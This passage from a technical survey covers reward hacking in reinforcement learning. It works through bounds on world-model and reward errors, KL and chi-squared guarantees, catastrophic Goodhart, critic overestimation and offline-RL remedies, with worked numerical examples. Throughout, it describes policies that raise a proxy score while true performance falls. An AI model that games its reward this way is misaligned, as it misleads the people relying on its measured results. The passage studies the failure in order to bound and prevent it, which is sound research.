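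The definition can take training into account by applying only to the policies that a learner passes through. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this for an idealised model of training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects answers. The proxy is the share of answers that the checker accepts, and the true reward is the share that are both accepted and correct. Hacking occurs if, between two moments in training, the proxy rises and the true reward falls. Suppose the checker at first accepts 65 answers in 100, of which 60 are correct. If it later accepts 82, of which 62 are correct, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong has tripled, but this isn't hacking, because the number of correct answers has also risen. If it instead accepts 85, of which only 55 are correct, this is hacking, because the number of correct answers has fallen.

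## Bounds on how much an exploited error can cost

The existence proofs don't show how large the loss from a wrong ranking can be, but several other theorems bound it. Each bound depends on some property of the errors, such as the largest error the world model makes anywhere, and some of these properties are much easier to measure than others.

### Errors in the dynamics

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's return in a world model can differ from its return in reality. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward function is correct. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that the two returns differ by at most

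h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

and that no smaller limit holds in every case.

The proof compares the probabilities of being in each state after t steps when the same policy is run in reality and in the model. The *overlap* is the probability that the two distributions have in common. It starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. Rewards are identical on the overlap and differ by at most 1 elsewhere, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. Summing this bound over all steps, with the usual discounting, gives the formula.

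With δ = 0.01, the limit is 1 at h = 11 and about 49.7 at h = 100. The older form of the lemma gives h(h − 1)δ, which is 1.1 at h = 11 and 99 at h = 100. No return can exceed 100 when h = 100, so a limit of 99 is almost useless. The older limit is looser because its proof adds a new error of δ at every step, and so eventually counts more misplaced probability than is possible.

The new limit is exact in the worst case, where a robot really stays forever in a state with reward 1, but the model predicts that at each step it will slip with probability δ into a state with reward 0 and never get out. Most errors do less damage. For example, the vacuum cleaner's world model, which wrongly predicted that half of all crossings fail, has δ = 0.5. With h = 10 and rewards between 0.2 and 1, the limit is about 6.5, but the model's actual errors were 1.31 for the one-way policy and 0.22 for the shuttling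 policy.

A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value under the model can lose up to twice the limit, because the estimate may be too low by the full limit for the truly best policy and too high by the same amount for the chosen one. At h = 100 and δ = 0.01, this bound allows a loss of up to 99.5 out of a possible 100.

Lobel and Parr's theorem also covers a faulty reward. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ρ in any state, the limit becomes h − (1 − ρ)h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). With ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and h = 11, the limit is 2. The reward error alone would allow 1.1 and the dynamics error alone 1, so the joint limit is slightly below their sum. But ρ must also bound the reward error in imagined states, as in Timor and colleagues' bound. For the delivery robot, even if the designers capped the learned reward at 1, ρ would be 1 and the limit would be h, which permits any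 error.

### A safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the lemma to find how far ahead a learner can plan before large inversions become possible. Let B be the limit on the model's error for any one policy when the reward is correct. In a large inversion, π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality, but π′ is better than π by more than ε in the model. These two gaps add up to more than 2ε. Their sum also equals the model's error on π plus its error on π′, which is at most 2B. A large inversion therefore requires B > ε, so none can occur in any policy class if the horizon is short enough that B ≤ ε.

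Setting B = ε and rearranging gives

(h − 1)(h − ε) = ε/δ

The larger solution for h is the *safe horizon*. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the equation is (h − 1)² = 100, so the safe horizon is 11. Because the left-hand side is always less than h², any horizon below √(ε/δ), here 10, is safe. Doubling the horizon therefore requires cutting the model error to roughly a quarter. To plan at h = 100 with the same tolerance, the model could misplace only about one part in 9,800 of the probability at each step.

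The published safe horizon assumes a correct reward, but the same addition works with Lobel and Parr's joint limit. If the reward may also be wrong by 0.1, the safe horizon for ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 falls from 11 to about 6.7.

Designers must know δ to use any of these formulas. In a small environment, they can estimate it by trying every action in every state many times. In a large one, they can measure the model's error only in the states they visit, and one bad prediction in an unvisited state can raise the maximum. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trains an estimate of the cumulative model error around each state and plans further ahead where that estimate is low, which made policy learning more efficient in its experiments. The estimate helps in choosing a horizon, but it isn't the guaranteed maximum that the theorem requires.

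The theorem compares reality and the model at the *same* horizon, so it leaves out any loss from the safe horizon being too short. If the designers care about the next hundred steps and the learner plans for eleven, the model may match reality perfectly over those eleven steps while the learner pursues a goal that is too short-sighted.

### How the horizon limits the choice of policies

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, put both costs in one bound. They consider a learner that estimates the dynamics by trying each action in each state n times and counting the results. It plans with horizon h, but the designers judge it with a longer horizon H. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best policy is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

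(H − h) + 2h² √( ln(2·S·A·N/p) / 2n )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and the second is the cost of trusting the estimated model.

N is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of dynamics, with the reward and planning horizon held fixed. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is just one such policy unless actions tie. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. For example, suppose a policy is optimal for some dynamics at γ = 0.8, and the environment is then changed so that at each step the state stays the same with probability 5/9 and otherwise follows the original dynamics. At γ = 0.9, every policy's return in the changed environment is exactly double its old return, so the same policy is still optimal.

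For γ close enough to 1, almost any policy can be optimal under some dynamics. The dynamics could send the learner permanently to the highest-reward state if it follows the policy, and to a worse state if it deviates once. With a long horizon, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward. Jiang and colleagues show that N then reaches at least A^(S−2), out of A^S deterministic policies. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of policies that a model error could make look best.

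The bound grows slowly with the number of policies, N, because N appears inside a logarithm and a square root. For ten states, two actions and p = 0.05, raising N from 1 to all 1,024 deterministic policies increases the second term by only 43%. Raising h from 10 to 100 with N fixed multiplies it by 100. The number of policies matters more in large environments, where ln N can grow in proportion to the number of states.

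The bound is also far too loose to set a horizon directly. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) evaluated it for random ten-state tasks with a true γ of 0.99. Following the bound would mean planning only for the immediate reward with fewer than 50,000 samples of each transition, and planning over the full horizon with more than 900,000. Jiang and colleagues found that intermediate horizons worked best on the same kind of task with only 5 to 50 short trajectories of data. In another test, the return predicted by the estimated model kept rising with γ, while the real return rose and then fell. The best γ rose with more data, and *POMRL* (2022) reports the same shift when the planner starts from a better initial guess about the dynamics.

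Unlike δ, most quantities in this bound are available, since designers know n, S and A and can replace N with A^S. But the bound requires n independent trials of every action in every state, which a robot with a camera can't collect, and the theorem doesn't cover a neural network that generalises from one state to another. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) tightens the bound for some models by accounting for how strongly actions affect transitions, but the tighter bound is of limited use because designers lack the true model. For practical use, Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, which means planning with a model fitted to part of the data and scoring the policy in a model fitted to the rest. In their tests this came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size, although a model fitted to a small validation set gives biased scores.

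A second theorem by Jiang and colleagues covers the case where the learner also estimates the reward from samples. It replaces N with a measure of how easily the policies' values can fit random noise, and calculating that measure requires the true values. The bound covers errors in the reward and the dynamics together, but only those caused by having too few samples. It would not cover the error in the delivery robot's reward, because the raters preferred clear photographs every time and more ratings of the same kind would not have changed that.

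The horizon and the number of policies also matter when a learner infers the reward from demonstrations. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the error of the inferred reward in terms of these two quantities, and lowering the discount factor γ reduces both.

### Larger classes and more distant policies

Besides shortening the horizon, designers can restrict a policy class by, for example, using a smaller network or making the learner act at random some of the time. Arumugam and colleagues give a bound that covers any restriction. The loss is at most the amount by which the best policy in the class falls short of the optimal policy, plus twice the largest gap between estimated and true return within the class. They state the bound for world models, but the proof relies only on the learner picking the policy with the highest estimated return, so the bound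 holds whatever causes the error in the estimates.

In the delivery example, suppose the best possible policy is the careful one, which delivers 95% of the time and has an estimated return of 0.855.

| Policies available | Shortfall | Twice the largest gap | Bound on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| A, careful | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| A, careful, B | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

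Adding the careful policy lowers the bound, and adding the policy that only takes photographs raises it far above the largest possible loss. As a class grows, the shortfall never rises and the largest gap never falls. Designers can know this without measuring anything, but they can't find the size of the largest gap without evaluating the policies they have not tried.

The single-author preprint *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) applies the same ordering to language models. If one policy class contains another, its largest overestimate is at least as large as the other's. The result ranks methods such as training a model's weights and rewriting its prompt only if someone first shows that one can produce every behaviour the other can. It doesn't predict which method will find an exploit first.

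It is tempting to rank classes by how far their policies lie from the *reference policy*, the one from which training starts. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π₀(y) )

Here π₀ is the reference policy and the sum runs over all outputs y. The KL divergence is 0 if the policies are identical and grows as π favours outputs that π₀ rarely produces. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

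Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs, each with probability 1/3 under the reference policy. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1. One policy class contains the reference and a policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, which is 0.280 nats from the reference. Another contains the reference and a policy with probabilities 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, which is only 0.013 nats away. The largest overestimate is 0.333 in the first class and 0.4 in the second, because the more distant policy lowers the probability of the second output while the nearer one raises it.

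### Average errors in a learned reward

Designers usually check a learned reward by measuring its average error on data similar to its training data. Suppose 80% of the delivery robot's rated runs ended in delivery, 19.9% ended with the robot stuck and 0.1% ended with only a photograph. The learned reward's errors on these outcomes are 0.1, 0 and 0.95, so its average error is 0.081, of which the photographs contribute less than 0.001. Policy B only takes photographs, so the learned reward's average error on its runs is 0.95.

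In general, if the average error is e, a behaviour that makes up a share q of the data can have an error as large as e/q. A low average error therefore doesn't ensure low *regret*, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. A guarantee also needs a limit on how much more often each state and action occurs under the policy than in the data. If the largest such ratio is k (1,000 for policy B), the error in the policy's average reward is at most k times the average error on the data.

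A KL limit is a common way to stop a policy from moving too far from its reference. Wahi works out what it achieves when the reward error is bounded. Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest error, R̂ − R, over all outputs. Moving from π₀ to π changes the average error by at most M times the share of probability that moves. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, that share is at most √(KL/2). The gap between proxy return and true return can therefore widen by at most

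M √(KL/2)

Designers can measure almost everything in the bound. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 2. They can estimate the KL divergence of a language model by sampling its outputs and comparing the probabilities that the new and reference models assign to them. To measure the initial gap, they need people to assess a sample of the reference model's outputs. For a robot, the KL divergence has to cover whole trajectories, because small changes in each action can add up to very different destinations. Limiting the length of edits to a prompt would not limit the change in a model's outputs, because a one-line instruction can change them completely.

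At 2 nats or more, the bound is uninformative because it allows the gap to widen by all of M. Best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, can approach 2 nats with about 20 draws.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers usually choose a proxy that tracks the true reward well under familiar behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a good guide to commuting time when people drive normally. The paper therefore requires the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the reference policy does.

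Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return minus a suitable penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true return. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the visit counts of the two policies:

χ² = Σ F(s, a)²/F₀(s, a) − 1

Here F and F₀ are the visit counts of the new and the reference policy, scaled so that each set adds up to 1.

A short derivation shows where the divergence comes from. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). A new policy can exploit the remainder by visiting states where it is high. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this raises its average by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². Hence

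true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r

with both gains in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is positive, the true return must have risen. A stronger correlation allows the policy to move further before the guarantee runs out.

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy concentrates on outcomes that are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces an outcome once in a thousand runs, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a χ² divergence of 999. It also matters that the divergence is computed from visit counts rather than action probabilities. If the reference policy enters a dead end with probability 0.001 at each step and a new policy does so with probability 0.01, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is 0.014 nats per step. After a hundred steps, however, the chance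 of being in the dead end is 63% under the new policy, compared with 10% under the reference policy.

To use this bound, people must score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour by the true reward, which gives r and the standard deviations. This is feasible if careful assessment comes close to the true reward. The divergence is harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, so the penalty used in training is an estimate.

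### Wahi's five outputs

Wahi's example has only five outputs, so these limits can be compared with the actual outcome. The reference policy produces outputs a to e with the probabilities below. One proxy overrates the rare outputs d and e, and the other overrates output a, which is both the most common and the worst.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Rare-error proxy | Common-error proxy |
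|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The reference policy's true return is 0.3085. Under the rare-error proxy, the probability that best-of-n selection returns a given output has an exact formula. If C is the probability that a single draw gives that output or one with a lower proxy score, then Cⁿ is the probability that all n draws do. Subtracting the same quantity for the output with the next-lower proxy score gives the probability that selection returns the given output. The chi-squared guarantees in the next table follow from these probabilities.

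| Draws | Proxy return | True return | KL (nats) | Guaranteed change in true return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 1.11 | at least +0.30 | +0.37 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | 2.95 | at least +0.01 | +0.05 |
| 128 | 0.957 | 0.261 | 3.54 | at least −0.24 | −0.05 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 5.30 | at least −1.12 | −0.21 |

The first few draws mostly replace a with c, which raises the true return. After about eight draws, selection starts to replace c with d and e. The proxy return continues to rise while the true return falls, and by 128 draws the true return is lower than with no selection. Wahi finds the same pattern when a flexible policy optimises the proxy under a gradually weaker KL penalty. The policy's true return peaks at about 0.666 and falls to 0.398 at the weakest penalty tested.

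The chi-squared guarantee is close to the actual value at eight draws and still positive at 64. Pinsker's bound is much looser. At eight draws, it allows the gap between proxy and true return to widen by up to 0.75, but the gap actually widens by 0.10. At 64 draws, the bound exceeds the whole range of the error.

These guarantees rely on the exact correlation, which is 0.93 for the rare-error proxy. Designers would have to estimate it from samples. A hundred samples from the reference policy have a 61% chance of containing no e, which would leave the designers with no evidence about the output that selection eventually favours.

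With the common-error proxy, a bad policy lies close to the reference policy. Always producing a is only 0.69 nats away and has a true return of 0. A limit of 1 nat would rule out always producing e but allow always producing a. Wahi also models prompting as a family of policies that can shift probability in only one direction or its reverse, by a limited amount. This restriction helps under the rare-error proxy, where the true return ends at 0.603. Under the common-error proxy, the same family reaches a true return of 0.042. Checking the correlation before training would have exposed this proxy, since the correlation is −0.43 under the reference policy.

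### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Pinsker's bound requires the reward error to have a finite range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen without that condition when language models are trained on human ratings in the usual way. This training maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model, with the strength of the penalty set by a coefficient β.

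The result depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential, such as e^(−t) or e^(−t/100). If that probability is 1/t², a new policy could copy the reference policy except that it produces scores above t with probability 10/t. These outputs alone add at least 10 to the average score. For t = 1,000, the new policy raises their probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, which gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.08 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the divergence is below 0.0002 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at t = 1,000, and a larger t would not reduce it.

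Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily low KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true return is no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that the proxy return can rise without any real improvement, even under a strong KL penalty. It doesn't imply that the true return falls far below the reference policy's.

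They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true return grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

The negative theorem also does not show that training will find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues think that, under a fixed penalty, the KL divergence and the proxy return are more likely to grow together, so real improvement remains possible. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. If rare extreme outputs already produce most of the proxy return, training may raise it further, without increasing the KL divergence, by making those outputs more extreme and letting ordinary answers get worse. A bounded reward prevents this problem.

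Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring the KL divergence on visit counts doesn't remove the weakness. Using the chi-squared divergence does, if the proxy's variance is finite. For example, if scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, the policy described above has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000 at t = 1,000, and the divergence grows with t.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two small open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, and so were the other model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found one with a score of 2.24, compared with the usual average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write this text that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35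 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Neither model showed the kind of tail the theorem requires. The evidence from sampling is limited, because 16,000 texts will usually miss an output that occurs once in a million.

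## Experiments on errors in learned value functions

When a simulated task has an exact score and the agent uses no world model, any gap between estimated and true return comes from the critic. Researchers can therefore measure the critic's error by running a policy many times and comparing the average return with the critic's estimate.

### From random errors to overestimates

*Q-learning*, one of the oldest methods that use a critic, estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

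r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, Q is the current estimate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this maximum turns random errors into overestimates.

Take again the case of equally good options, here n actions, whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The largest error is below x only if all n errors are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)ⁿ. The average of the largest error is therefore

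(n − 1)/(n + 1)

which is 0.6 for four actions. For errors between −ε and ε, multiply by ε. Equal values are the worst case. If the best action leads the others by more than 2ε, errors can't change which action has the highest estimate, and the average overestimate is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

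Q-learning then uses the inflated maximum as a training target for the previous state. Training estimates on other estimates is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose a task never gives a reward, every state has four actions, γ = 0.9, and the estimates have new errors between −1 and 1 after each round of fitting. If the estimates start at 0, the average target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the first round and 0.9 × (0.54 + 0.6) = 1.03 in the second, and it eventually settles at 5.4. With γ = 0.99, it settles at 59.4.

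This overestimate builds up with distance from the goal, whereas one of the same size everywhere would be harmless. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches a goal. The correct values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away, so the robot can find the goal by moving towards higher values. If the maximum over actions is always too high by c, the value one step away is γ(1 + c) instead of γ. Once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), the estimates rise with distance from the goal and lead the robot away from it. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.067 and the limit on γ is about 0.94.

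Lowering γ has a drawback on long paths, because it leaves neighbouring values so close together that small errors can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on a path of 60 steps with five actions, Q-learning should fail at every γ unless the errors stay below 0.0094.

Thrun and Schwartz tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to steer round an obstacle, comparing six ways of approximating the values. The most successful one failed completely once the discount factor γ reached 0.98. With one of the weaker ones, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in the task could be higher than 1. The calculations assume independent errors, but they concede that the errors of real approximators generally depend on one another, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

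### Taking the lower of two critics

One remedy, proposed in *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), is to choose the action with one set of estimates and value it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, the error that made an action look best does not predict its error in the other set. The average bias is then zero when the actions have equal true values, but the method can underestimate the highest value when they differ. Suppose two actions are worth 0.5 and 0, again with errors between −1 and 1. The ordinary maximum averages 0.64, which is above the true maximum of 0.5. The paired method picks the worse action 28% of the time, so it averages only 0.36.

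Robots with continuous motor commands have too many actions to compare one by one. *Actor-critic* methods instead train a second network, the actor, by adjusting its actions in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. These methods don't take an explicit maximum, but Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that the overestimation bias still occurs. Their proof compares two policies, one produced by a small step along the critic's gradient and the other by an equally small step along the true gradient. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the first policy as for the second, while the second policy's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy on average, it can't underestimate the first, which is the one that training produces. Any error in the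 critic's gradient will typically make the estimate too high.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method, on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Throughout the million steps of training, they compared the critic's average estimate across 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 runs of the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the return on both tasks.

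A delayed copy of the critic hardly helped as the second set of estimates, because the policy changed so slowly that the copy was nearly identical. Two separately trained critics reduced the bias but didn't remove it, since they learned from the same data and from each other's estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore trained both critics towards a target that uses the lower of their two estimates. In the earlier example of four equally good actions, one critic would overestimate the value of its chosen action by 0.6 on average. Valuing that action with a second, independent critic would give an average error of 0, and taking the lower of the two estimates would give −0.07. They prefer this small underestimate because the policy avoids underrated actions, so such errors tend not to spread.

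The full method, TD3, also updates the policy less often than the critics and adds noise to the actions used in the targets. The table gives average returns over ten trials, with and without the lower-of-two rule.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

The rule made a large difference on three tasks and almost none on HalfCheetah. The best HalfCheetah score in the comparison, 10,307, came from the delayed-copy variant, which had barely reduced overestimation in the earlier measurements. How much overestimation harms performance therefore depends on the task, and a critic that overestimates values can still rank actions well enough to train a good policy.

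Another test on Hopper separates errors in fitting the critic from the effect of training a policy on them. Critics usually train towards targets computed from a slowly updated copy of their own weights. Fujimoto and colleagues tried updating the copy faster, up to the point of no delay. With a fixed policy, faster updates made the estimates more volatile, but they still converged to similar values. When the policy kept training on the critic's estimates, the fast-updating versions diverged.

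Some algebra from the same paper helps explain this. The *mismatch* is the amount by which a critic's estimate exceeds its training target. The critic's total error for a policy is the discounted sum of the mismatches along the path the policy takes, or in the earlier notation, the inner product of the mismatches and the visit counts. A constant mismatch of 0.1 adds up to 10 when γ = 0.99. A fixed policy has fixed visit counts, but a policy in training can raise its estimate by moving towards states with large positive mismatches. Limiting that movement should help. Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021) derived an upper bound on the critic's error that falls as successive policies get closer in KL divergence, in *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*. They report that penalising large policy changes reduced the error on a range of simulated control tasks.

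### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the experiments described so far, the learner kept acting while it trained, which gives some protection against overestimation. If the critic overrates an action, the policy takes it, the environment returns a lower reward than predicted, and the next update lowers the estimate. The error may also be useful, because it leads the learner to try actions it has little data on. But corrections can lag behind the errors. DDPG collected new experience throughout the Hopper and Walker2d measurements, and its critic still overestimated values.

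*Offline* reinforcement learning lacks this correction. Designers use it when trial and error would be too slow or dangerous, and train a policy entirely from records of what some earlier policy did. Each update needs a value estimate for the action the new policy would take in the next state. If the records contain nothing like that action, the network extrapolates from other actions, with no observations to check the result against. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting error *extrapolation error*.

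"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" tested DDPG on Hopper with three kinds of data. In one test, a new learner trained on all the data from another learner's million steps of noisy exploration. In another, it trained on a million steps by an expert. In the third and best-controlled test, two learners trained side by side with the same algorithm on identical data, but only one of them acted in the environment. The passive learner did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active learner's stayed stable. The shared data showed the consequences of the active learner's mistakes but not of the passive learner's.

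The learner also failed to learn the task when trained on expert records. It soon moved to actions the expert never took, because the critic assigned them high values. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), tested algorithms that learned from the records of a single policy. Most did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and those that performed best also had stable value estimates.

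### Staying near the data or lowering the estimates

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts which actions the learner may take. A generative model trained on the records produces several actions typical of the current state, a second network may adjust each one within a fixed range, and the learner takes the one with the highest estimated value. Designers can set the breadth of the policy class by choosing the number of candidate actions and the size of the adjustment range. The learner imitates the data when there is one candidate and no adjustment, but with no limit on either, it becomes ordinary Q-learning and can again reach every action the critic overrates.

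BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in every test, although plain imitation did better than BCQ on expert data. BCQ also far outperformed a noisy expert after training on 100,000 of its steps, in which the experimenters had replaced the expert's actions with random ones 30% of the time and added noise to them the rest of the time. A learner can therefore stay close to the data without copying its mistakes.

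Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in small environments without randomness, a learner can evaluate a policy exactly if the policy takes only recorded actions, because one record of each transition is enough. From any recorded state, the best such policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. In a random environment, exact evaluation may need infinitely many records.

The alternative is to leave the policy class broad and lower the estimates for actions with little support in the data. Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 adding artificial training points with low values wherever real ones were sparse. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) builds the idea into the critic's training objective. Besides the usual fitting error, the method (CQL) penalises high estimates for actions the new policy favours and rewards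 high estimates for actions in the data.

Solving for the best fit in a single state shows what the penalty does. If the records contain action a with frequency b(a) and the new policy takes it with probability π(a), the fitted estimate is

Q(a) = target − α( π(a)/b(a) − 1 )

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old policy chose x 90% of the time and y 10%, and the new policy reverses these frequencies. With α = 0.1, the estimate for y falls by 0.8 and the estimate for x rises by 0.09. The new policy's average estimate falls by 0.71, which is α times the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for a faulty reward uses the same divergence, computed from visit counts.

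Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the states covered by the data, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is no higher than the true value if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The guarantee applies to the policy's average value, so the critic may still overrate a common action such as x. It also requires every action to appear in the data. If b(a) were 0, nothing in the objective would oppose the penalty, and in a table of values the estimate would fall without limit. On their benchmarks, CQL often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods.

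Another weakness of the formula is that the reduction depends on how rare an action is and not on how good it is, so an excellent action loses as much value as an equally rare disastrous one. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random records for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. Some of that fall may be due to having fewer expert records to learn from. But a learner that stays near the average behaviour in such a dataset also stays near random behaviour. BCQ would run the same risk if its generative model rarely proposed the expert's actions.

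### When the policy class is too narrow

A narrow policy class can also cause errors in the critic. In Q-learning the policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state, so the network's limits restrict both the estimates and the policies. A training target may assume that the learner will take the best-looking action in every later state, even if no setting of the weights produces all those choices together. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call the resulting error *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

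The example has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄, and no discounting. Action a₂ moves the learner one state along, and taking it in s₄ earns 2 and ends the episode. Action a₁ ends the episode, except in s₁, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the learner to s₄. The best plan is to take a₂ in every state, for a return of 2.

The critic has only two weights, u and v, which produce all eight estimates.

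| State | Estimate for a₁ | Estimate for a₂ | Best weights (a₁, a₂) | Learned weights (a₁, a₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | v | 0.8u | 0.5, −1.6 | 0.279, −0.188 |
| s₂ | 0 | 0.8u | 0, −1.6 | 0, −0.188 |
| s₃ | 0 | −u | 0, 2 | 0, 0.235 |
| s₄ | v | −u | 0.5, 2 | 0.279, 0.235 |

The learner can't get a return of 2, because choosing a₂ in s₂ requires u above 0 and choosing it in s₃ requires u below 0. The best achievable policy takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₄, which returns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights u = −2 and v = 0.5 produce this policy.

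Q-learning doesn't find those weights. When the learner explores by taking each action half the time, it settles at u = −0.235 and v = 0.279. The estimate for a₁ in s₄ is then slightly higher than the estimate for a₂, so the learner passes up the reward of 2 and gets only 0.3. The update for a₂ in s₂ causes this. Its target is the highest estimate in s₃, which is positive only because u is negative. The update raises u to match that target, which removes the reason the target is positive. If we leave out this update and solve for the weights again, they settle at about −0.43 and 0.29, and the learner takes a₂ in s₄ and gets 0.5.

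This failure would occur even if the rewards and transitions were known exactly, so more data wouldn't help. It also doesn't come from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates. The critic slightly underestimates the final policy, valuing the first action at 0.279 when the true return is 0.3. A separate estimate for every state and action would remove the conflict, so here a broader policy class fixes the problem. Lu and colleagues argue that a larger network is only a partial fix, because any network of fixed size rules out some combination of choices.

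They also constructed a task in which training with γ = 0 gives a better policy than training with γ = 1, even when both policies are evaluated at γ = 1. Jiang and colleagues explained the success of short horizons by pointing to a world model estimated from too little data. Delusional bias is another explanation, and it applies even when the learner has perfect information.

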